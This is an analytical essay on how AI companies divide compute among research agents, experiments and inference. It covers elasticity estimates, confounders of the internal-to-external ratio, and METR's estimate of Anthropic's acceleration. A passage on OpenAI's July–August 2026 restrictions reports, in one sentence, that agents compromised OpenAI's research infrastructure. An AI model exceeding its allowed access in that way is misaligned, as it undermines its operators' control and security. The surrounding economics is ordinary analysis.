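Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, the budget is 100 and people supply 10 units of labour. Then E = √p × A, and substituting this into the budget gives A = (100 + 10p) ÷ (√p + p). When p is 4, A is 23.3. People supply 10 of those units and agents supply the other 13.3, which uses 53.3 units of compute and leaves 46.7 for experiments. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p. Its last two columns give the agents' share of compute at elasticities of 1 and 2.

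| Compute per unit of agent labour (p) | Agents' share of compute, σ = 0.5 | Agents' share of labour, σ = 0.5 | Research output, σ = 0.5 (start = 1) | Agents' share of compute, σ = 1 | Agents' share of compute, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 42% | 14% | 1.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 53% | 57% | 1.7 | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 45% | 82% | 3.0 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 93% | 5.0 | 49% | 80% |
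| 0.01 | 9% | 99% | 9.1 | 50% | 99% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the agents' share of compute rises and then falls, even though they do more of the labour throughout. Labour is scarce at first, so the company gives up many experiments to get more of it. Once labour is plentiful, experiments are the scarce input. As agents come to need less compute for the same work, the company can get the labour it wants from fewer chips and move the rest to experiments. At an elasticity of 1 the agents' share levels off at 50%, and at 2 it keeps rising.

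The agents' share of compute peaks when the fraction of labour they do equals the elasticity, σ. Suppose agents do 30% of the labour and become 1% cheaper. With the same chips, the company gets 1% more agent labour, or 0.3% more labour in total. At an elasticity of 0.5, it wants 0.5% more labour per experiment, so it moves chips from experiments to agents. If agents already do 80% of the labour, the same chips give it 0.8% more labour, which is more than it wants, so it moves chips back to experiments. In the example, the peak comes at a p of about 5.4, when agents do half the labour and take 54% of the compute. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no peak, because agents can't do more than all of the labour.

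The budget, the number of people and the weights affect the height of the peak but not this rule. The example starts with very scarce labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about 67% of what AI companies spend on research and researchers' pay the rest. If the weights match that starting point and the elasticity is still 0.5, the agents' share of research compute peaks at only 10%. A company whose agents use a tenth of its research compute could therefore be near the start of the rise or already at the peak.

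The compute share is also a poor guide to how fast research is going. As p falls from 100 to 25, agents' share of compute rises from zero to 42%, and research output rises by 7%. As p falls from 1 to 0.01, their share drops from 45% to 9%, and output triples.

A growing budget can also raise the agents' share of compute, even if the agents don't improve. At a p of 25, doubling the budget from 100 to 200 raises that share from 42% to 63%, because the company has twice the chips but no more people. The agents' share of the labour also rises, from 14% to 33%, so more of the research is automated.

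The speed of the rise and fall depends on how quickly p drops. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools several estimates into a baseline in which the amount AI gets done per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, p would take two years to fall from 25 to 4 and another six and a half to reach 0.01. The pooled estimates differ by a factor of ten, and automation itself might make p fall faster.

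### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies have combined compute and staff. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

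They fitted this to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more of it per person.

Raw compute may be the wrong measure, though, because as models grow, experiments need more compute to be informative about the largest ones. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They calculated this number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute it used to train that year's models. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

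So, depending on which measure is right, the same data imply either that the agents' share of compute will keep rising or that it will start to fall almost as soon as agents are useful. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which measure is right, but they point out that adding training compute to the regression changed the result a great deal, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right one.

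The data on research compute are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies, so they assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

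The level of the ratio is doubtful too. Their training figures add up the compute behind released models. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that other development took about nine times as much compute as those models' final runs, rather than a third as much. A constant error wouldn't bias the elasticity, but a ratio that drifted over ten years would.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every robustness check, but one check seems to me an exception. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89. If the true value is below 1, the agents' share eventually falls, but the estimate's margin of error includes 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49.

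The elasticity could also change over time. In a forum discussion of the estimates, Whitfill considered whether it might start above 1 and later fall below it, so that progress accelerates for a while and then fizzles. The agents' share of compute could then rise for years with no sign of levelling off, and then fall.

Other researchers have borrowed their figures from other work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from a model of how AI automation affects the economy, with a range of 0 to 0.83. But that figure describes how well research tasks substitute for one another, and Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues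 for a value between about 0.83 and 1, mostly from judgement about how AI research works.

| Source | Elasticity | When the agents' share of compute would peak |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | Never |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with different prices | 0.89 | When agents do 89% of the labour |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | About 0 | Almost at once |
| Epoch AI, from manufacturing | 0.7 | When agents do 70% |
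| Forethought, by judgement | 0.83 to 1 | When agents do 83% or more, or never |

No better estimate has appeared since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. Using agents in place of some of the people would make this cheaper. An even cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

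The survey would probably not tell us much about σ. If the two inputs start out equally important, doubling only the number of researchers raises output by 33% when σ is 0.5, 41% when it is 1 and 46% when it is 2. I doubt managers can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, output would double when σ is 0.5, rise tenfold when it is 1 and rise thirtyfold when it is 2. Experiments would need to change the inputs by large factors to distinguish these cases, and agents may be the only practical way to do that.

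### Would scarce experiments hold back automated research?

Most of the interest in the elasticity comes from a dispute about whether AI could cause a *software intelligence explosion*. This is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, the improved AI improves it further, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, a shortage of chips could stop the loop however many agents a company runs.

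Writing for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case, arguing that research needs data from experiments as well as thought. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They admit that this coincidence doesn't show how far thought can replace experiments. But if σ is 0.7, as in manufacturing, they expect the loop to fade before software becomes ten times as efficient.

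The size of the limit follows from the output formula. If labour becomes unlimited while experiments stay fixed, and σ is below 1, research can go at most

(1 ÷ s)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times as fast, where s is the share of research spending that goes to experiments at the start. Forethought calculates these limits with a share of one-half. The last column uses two-thirds, close to Ho and Whitfill's guess.

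| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up if experiments start at half of spending | If they start at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Forethought finds the low limits implausible because unlimited, highly capable researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every part of the software. It thinks they could surely make progress ten times as fast, and probably thirty times, and it derives an elasticity of at least 0.83 from the thirtyfold figure. But that derivation assumes that experiments account for half of spending. If they account for two-thirds, an elasticity of 0.83 limits the speed-up to less than eight times, and a thirtyfold limit requires an elasticity of about 0.89. Forethought itself points out that a sceptic could just as well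 accept the low limit.

Forethought also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Most are also short-run estimates. Over longer periods, firms find production methods that make better use of whatever is abundant, and fast agents might reorganise research in this way within weeks. These seem like good reasons not to rely on the manufacturing figures, but they aren't evidence for any particular figure in AI research.

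The Forethought objection that matters most for the compute split is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. In the worked example, if p is 1 and the compute needed per agent and per experiment both fall by a factor of 100, the agents' share of compute rises from 45% to 50%. If only the compute needed per agent falls, their share drops to 9%. So the later fall in the agents' share depends on the compute needed per agent falling faster than the compute needed per experiment.

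This may not hold if the useful experiments are close in size to the largest models. If each useful experiment needed ten times as much compute while p stayed at 1, the agents' share would drop from 45% to 16%. Forethought replies that software progress should have slowed over the past decade if such experiments were essential, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and the number of near-frontier experiments fell. According to Forethought, progress hasn't slowed.

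Later work on where software progress comes from weakens that reply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations from the period on small models, added others from the literature, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the remainder seems to come from innovations that help more as models get bigger. For example, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

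Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Ho, suggests that measured software progress may have stayed fast because companies kept training larger models, which benefit more from a few old ideas. In that case, the past decade doesn't show that researchers can keep finding improvements with small experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues only ran experiments up to 10^18 FLOP, and extrapolated to 10^23 to get their result for frontier models. Better training data could also explain much of the progress. Ho considers the bottleneck argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find ways around the bottleneck.

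Epoch AI and Forethought disagree less about how likely a software-only explosion is than about when a shortage of chips would start to matter. Epoch AI calls such an explosion unlikely by default but doesn't rule it out. Forethought gives it a 10–40% chance, defining it as software progress worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year and without more hardware. Forethought expects a chip shortage to have little effect until AI supplies roughly 100,000 times as much labour as people do.

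Even with plenty of chips, duplicated work would also limit research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams can do the same work, and that the second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. If duplication wastes experiments and labour alike, it slows research without changing how a company should divide its compute. If it mainly wastes the agents' labour, the company should give the agents a smaller share of its compute.

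### When agents can do only part of the work

The worked example assumes that agents can do everything people do. If they can't, their share of compute may fall long before automation is nearly complete.

Suppose each unit of planning, which only people can do, needs one unit of coding, which agents can do. If people supply 10 units of planning, at most 10 units of coding are useful. When each unit of coding takes 4 units of compute (p = 4), the agents need 40 units of compute. When p falls to 1, they need only 10. Their share of a budget of 100 drops from 40% to 10%, although they do the same work. If they then learn to plan, their share could rise again. A fall in the share could therefore mean either that agents do nearly everything or that people have become the bottleneck.

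Tadepalli's model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

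Tadepalli gives each improvement a score, which must exceed 1 for an explosion. Capability scores 3.45 and efficiency 1.07. In 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, both scores exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower score in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

If capability really is improving faster relative to what an explosion requires, agents will keep taking on new kinds of work before the old kinds come to need very little compute. That would tend to keep their share of compute rising for longer. But the capability estimate is based on METR's time horizons and assumes that an agent can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. This assumption may fail, because choosing which experiment to run may take a person ten minutes and still be harder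 for an agent than coding that would take a person a week.

### What growth models assume about the split

Most forecasting models assume a division of compute instead of deriving it. Whitfill and Wu's basic equation gives all inference compute to AI research, although they note that a smaller share is easy to substitute. Forethought holds experiment compute fixed and lets AI labour grow, so the agents never take chips from the experiments. Tadepalli fixes the agents' compute and leaves the allocation between agents, experiments and training to future research. These models therefore can't forecast how the split will change, even when their predictions about acceleration are clear.

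Forecasters have revised some of these assumptions. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledged that fixed compute limits how many experiments can run in parallel, but found plausible ways around the limit. It effectively set the elasticity at 1. In its later note on compute bottlenecks, Forethought said this was probably a bit too high. In the allocation model, lowering the elasticity slightly below 1 makes the share peak late and then fall, instead of leveling off.

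Ho and Whitfill show how much the assumed split can matter for acceleration. They estimate the *returns to research*, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. Returns above 1 imply an explosion if labour is the only input that matters. Their growth rates for OpenAI's compute, staff and software give returns of about 0.96. If experiments count for two-thirds of research and stay fixed, this falls by two-thirds to 0.32. Ho's later best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the two figures to about 2.0 and 0.67, implying an explosion only if experiments were not a constraint.

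Cunningham and colleagues include the agents' compute in the feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. One way to estimate the actual gain is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to the agents' inference by a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies, which they put between 0.15 and 0.3. For each point to add 15%, inference would have to take between half and all of research spending, including wages.

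Agents are far from that. In the previous section's central estimate for October, with 3,000 researchers, they use about 5% of OpenAI's compute. If development takes half of the company's compute, agents account for roughly a tenth of research spending, and each point on the index would add 3% at most. But Cunningham and colleagues also estimate this directly from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who said Claude made them four times as productive, and that gives 9% per point.

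The two estimates are hard to reconcile. The staff may have overstated the gain, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect. The value Cunningham and colleagues use for a more capable model may be too low, since it comes partly from research published in 2023, before coding agents. Or companies may not yet give agents as much compute as their usefulness justifies. The method assumes that companies already divide their spending in the best way, which is doubtful when use is growing so fast. OpenAI said in July that coding inference's share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months, so that share must have been below 1% at the start.

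If agents do about a quarter of the labour, in line with the share of research that Anthropic says Claude leads, the simple model predicts that agents' share of compute should still be rising at any elasticity above about 0.25. With an elasticity of 0.7, their share would start to fall only after they did 70% of the work. After that point, in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, each gain in capability would add less to research than the one before, because a smaller share of spending would go to agents.

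## Ruling out other causes of a change in the split

The share of compute that goes to internal inference can rise without any change in how a company does its research. Customers may have left, a large training run may have ended, or staff may be running agents on pointless tasks to climb a leaderboard. Someone who sees the share rise should check for causes like these before concluding that agents have taken over more of the work.

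A change of labels is the easiest cause to check. If a company starts counting synthetic data generation as internal inference instead of training, internal inference rises in a single month, training falls by the same amount, and the total stays the same. Sorting one month's jobs under both the old and new rules shows how much of the rise comes from the labels.

Agent use can also grow among employees who don't do AI research. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The research staff's use therefore needs to be counted separately.

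### Company growth and the internal-to-external ratio

Chan and colleagues recommend using the internal-to-external ratio, which is internal inference divided by external inference, to separate automation from company growth. The table shows how the ratio responds to other changes. The first row is a made-up company that uses 100 units of compute, and each later row makes one change to the first.

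| What happens | Training and experiments | Internal inference | External inference | Internal share of all compute | Internal-to-external ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Every use triples | 150 | 30 | 120 | 10% | 0.25 |
| A large training run ends and its chips sit idle | 20 | 10 | 40 | 14% | 0.25 |
| Customers halve their use and the chips sit idle | 50 | 10 | 20 | 13% | 0.50 |
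| Customers halve their use and experiments take the chips | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Agents do twice as much work | 50 | 20 | 40 | 18% | 0.50 |

If every use of compute triples, neither the ratio nor the internal share of all compute changes, so a change in either one can't be the result of uniform growth. The ratio has the advantage of leaving out training, which takes a lot of compute in some months and little in others. When the large training run ends, the internal share rises to 14% but the ratio stays the same.

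If a company hires researchers faster than it gains customers, the ratio rises even if each researcher uses agents as much as before. Dividing internal inference by the number of researchers corrects for this. At OpenAI, hiring can't explain much of the recent rise, because the median use per researcher quadrupled in about two months.

### Changes in customer demand

If customers halve their use, the ratio of internal to customer inference doubles to 0.50, just as it does when agents do twice the work. Looking at the amounts separately distinguishes the two cases, because internal inference stays at 10 units in the first and rises to 20 in the second.

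Customer use can fall short for reasons unrelated to research. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer its newest model at first only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government also put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos on an export control list three days after Fable 5 came out. That order barred foreign nationals, even those who work for Anthropic, so it restricted internal use too. Demand can also be lower than expected without government action. SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's user growth and revenue fell short of expectations in 2025. OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait".

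A fall in demand can even increase the amount of internal inference, which makes the cause harder to spot. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed itself to billions of dollars of compute while its customers remain free to leave. If they left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, and running agents on them would cost little extra. Suppose customers' use falls from 40 units to 20 and agents take 10 of the spare units. Internal inference doubles, and its ratio to customer use quadruples to 1.0. Some of this may be real automation, since the agents may be doing useful research, but the increase would probably reverse once customers came back. Timing can help identify this cause, because agent use rises only after customer use has fallen.

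Internal and external use also have to be measured in the same unit. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The median OpenAI researcher's monthly token output grew more than fiftyfold between November and June. These figures don't show that the ratio of internal to external use rose tenfold, because the first counts people, each of whom may also be using Codex more. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

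### Cheaper inference and new training methods

The research staff's internal inference is the product of three quantities:

internal inference = researchers × agent tasks per researcher × compute per task.

Automation mainly raises the number of tasks per researcher. More efficient software lowers the compute per task, and switching to a larger model raises it.

According to The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*, OpenAI has found one such saving. If the made-up company halved the compute for all its inference, the internal share would fall from 10% to 7% and the ratio would stay at 0.25. If the saving applied only to the models that customers use, the ratio would double to 0.50. Neither change would be evidence about automation.

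To check for this, the company can rerun a fixed set of research tasks and customer requests every few months and record how much compute they take. It can then estimate the number of internal tasks by dividing internal inference by the compute per task. If researchers hand over more work because agents need less compute per task, this estimate correctly rises, since agents are doing more.

A new training method can change the agents' share by changing how much compute everything else takes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rough example. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the techniques behind reasoning models, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could have reached the same performance.

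Suppose a company spends $1 billion on development compute, including $50 million for agents, and then makes that saving of $180 million. The agents' share rises from 5% to 6.1%, though nobody uses agents any differently. But the new techniques also need a lot of testing, which uses compute. If the company's development compute instead grew by 80%, in line with OpenAI's projected growth in 2025, and its agents still used $50 million, their share would fall to 2.8%. Agent compute per researcher stays the same in both cases, so it is a better measure when training methods change, as long as it excludes reinforcement learning.

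### Wasteful use

People may run agents for no good reason when their employer watches or rewards usage. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Amazon employees reportedly ran trivial tasks on an internal AI tool to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told them usage would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. Roytburg connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

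Meta's leaderboard covered roughly 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* considers much of this use senseless, and estimates that the tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and perhaps over $100 million after discounts. If Meta bought the tokens from Anthropic, the wasted ones would count as external inference at Anthropic and lower its internal-to-external ratio.

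But heavy token use isn't proof of waste. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. To check for waste, a company could take a random sample of agent tasks and ask whether anyone used the results. It should count a failed experiment as useful if it answered a question, or ordinary research will look wasteful.

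Another way to check for waste is to compare a company's output before and after its incentives change. According to Fortune (2026), Meta and Amazon dropped their tracking after employees had agents do useless tasks, and Uber capped employees' token spending after using up its 2026 AI budget in four months. If usage halves after such a change but output stays the same, about half of the earlier usage was probably waste. If output also falls, at least some of the lost usage was useful.

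### Applying the checks in order

Suppose a company's internal inference rises from 10 units to 40 in a year. The table removes the other causes one at a time, and the last column gives the growth that remains.

| Check | What the company finds | Remaining growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Internal inference rose from 10 units to 40 | 4.0 times |
| Changed labels | 4 of the 40 units are synthetic data that used to count as training | 3.6 times |
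| Use outside research | Other staff used 1 unit in the first year and 9 in the second | 3.0 times |
| Hiring | The number of researchers grew by 20% | 2.5 times |
| Compute per task | A larger model needs 25% more compute for the same task | 2.0 times |
| Waste | 10% of tasks were useless in the first year and 25% in the second | 1.7 times |

Part of the fourfold increase in compute comes from an increase of about two-thirds in useful agent tasks per researcher. Automation is a plausible explanation for that part, but researchers may instead be asking agents for extra work that nobody would have done before, such as a third set of charts.

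This calculation excludes external inference, so a fall in customer demand affects the result only if it frees chips for agents. Outsiders can rarely run all of these checks, since most require the company's own logs. They can still compare the ratio with the dates of new products and restrictions, and adjust for hiring if they can estimate the number of researchers.

### What the capital share adds

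The compute split has no entry for people. A company that adds agents and keeps all its researchers can have the same split as one that replaces half of them. Chan and colleagues propose a separate metric that includes pay, the *capital share*:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100.

If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should move from pay to compute, and the capital share should rise. But the share also rises when a company trains a larger model or when chips become more expensive. In this example, a company starts with $1 billion of research and development spending, which includes labour, compute and other costs.

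| What happens (amounts in $ million) | Training and experiments | Agents | Pay | Other | Capital share | Agents' share of development compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 550 | 50 | 350 | 50 | 60% | 8% |
| Agents replace some staff | 550 | 150 | 250 | 50 | 70% | 21% |
| The company does a much larger training run | 900 | 50 | 350 | 50 | 70% | 5% |
| Chip prices rise by half | 825 | 75 | 350 | 50 | 69% | 8% |

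The capital share rises to about 70% in all three cases, but the agents' share of development compute rises only when agents replace staff. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with the compute split. Prices do change. Sacra, for example, reports expensive short-term compute at Anthropic. Even together, the two metrics can't be used to detect waste, because useless agent tasks raise both.

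Pay is also hard to measure because AI companies give their staff a lot of stock. The lower estimate of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 is $3.3 billion to $4 billion, or 42–51% of its $7.81 billion in research and development costs. Leaving out stock pay would raise this capital share to 73–89%. New stock grants can cost a company more when its valuation rises, which lowers the capital share even if research hasn't changed.

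### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI's figures include a sharp change in chip use unrelated to automation. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provided containers for training, which are isolated environments where a model can run programs. OpenAI restored the service with significant new restrictions, and reinforcement learning used much less compute while teams adapted. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

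On August 7 OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra, its newest class of model, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Researchers could now run it only in more secure environments. In the following week, Astra's chip allocation fell a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other model classes rose 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to calculate how the chips were divided. If Astra had A units before August 7 and the other classes had B, then

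0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B was about 2.9 times A. For every 100 units before the restrictions, the division was:

| | Before August 7 | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 25 | 10 |
| Other model classes | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Astra's share fell from about 25% to 11% in a week, while the total fell by only 2%. OpenAI attributes this to researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models. Compute is valuable and flexible, so they found other uses for it when the new rules prohibited the old ones.

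The figures cover only the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, so they don't show whether coding agents received any of the chips. But a company could easily give spare chips to coding agents. If agents were already using 10 units, and OpenAI's researchers had given them the 13 units that went to other models, agent compute would have more than doubled in a week. Comparing the date of such a rise with the dates of incidents, new security rules and model releases would point to its cause.

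Another change came between July 20 and August 6, when most of the chip allocation for Astra's reinforcement learning experiments went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. Job categories alone would have missed this change, because the jobs were of the same kind as before and only their purpose was different. OpenAI's mid-August figures for agent use also come from this unsettled period, and the restrictions may have raised or lowered them.

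### Automation that leaves the split unchanged

Automation can also increase while the split stays the same. Suppose agents do 100 tasks a week at 0.1 units of compute each, and a year later they do 200 tasks a week at 0.05 units each. They now do twice as much work with the same 10 units. Once agents do nearly all the research labour, their share of compute may fall. Counting tasks as well as compute would reveal the change in both cases.

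The internal-to-external ratio can also stay the same as automation increases. A better coding model is useful to both a company's researchers and its customers. If both groups triple their use, the ratio stays at 0.25, just as it does when the whole company triples in size. Compute per researcher would distinguish the two cases, because it triples only if each researcher is using agents more.

The capital share may stay flat even if spending on agents rises, because people may also become more expensive. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, since AI makes each person more productive, and they think headcount could even rise. In the $1 billion example, the capital share would stay at 60% if spending on agents rose from $50 million to $150 million while pay rose from $350 million to $417 million.

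A single task that only people can do may also limit how much compute agents can use. Suppose a research director can approve 20 experiments a week, and agents use 10 of the company's 100 units of compute to write the code for them. The agents then learn to analyse the results, which takes 1 more unit. They now do everything except approve the experiments, but their share of compute has risen only from 10% to 11%, because the director still approves only 20 a week.

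OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. A company could look for such bottlenecks by recording how long agents' finished work waits for a person's decision. If the wait grows while the agents' share of compute stays flat, the agents may be able to do much more research than the company can currently use.

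## Checking the indicator against other evidence of faster research

If the compute that research agents use is a good sign of automation, and automation speeds up research, then a company whose agents use more compute should be improving its models faster. Two publications from November 2026 allow a partial check. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and OpenAI reported what its agents and researchers were producing.

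### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. It relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for the unreleased models, which it didn't test itself.

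METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, which puts old and new models on one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It could date unreleased models by the day each one became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
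|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9. The assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, recent models have improved by more than their scores suggest. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so a good fit is no reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.1.

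METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later increase. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own models are a better guide to its progress. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later rate look faster by comparison.

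The apparent speed-up could also be a single jump instead of a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could fit a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with no other change in the rate. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible, and including the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. The private version's central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

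### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Faster progress isn't by itself evidence of automation, because a similar acceleration happened before coding agents were in wide use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started making reasoning models and using more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, and found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of this faster period. The increase since October 2025 is therefore in addition to the earlier acceleration.

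METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

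METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the change. Companies have used more compute for training every year, and the earlier rate already reflects that steady growth. Training compute could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR could check for this because Anthropic gave it figures on the training compute used in each domain.

The evidence on AI use mostly describes AI helping people with their research, although staff also reported early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating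 AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight METR gave to the data on AI use. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Ruling out training compute still leaves the rest of development compute, including compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, since they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses the same weights as Kwa, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company doubles their compute, research goes twice as fast. AI contributes a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Dividing METR's 80% in proportion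 to these weights gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute.

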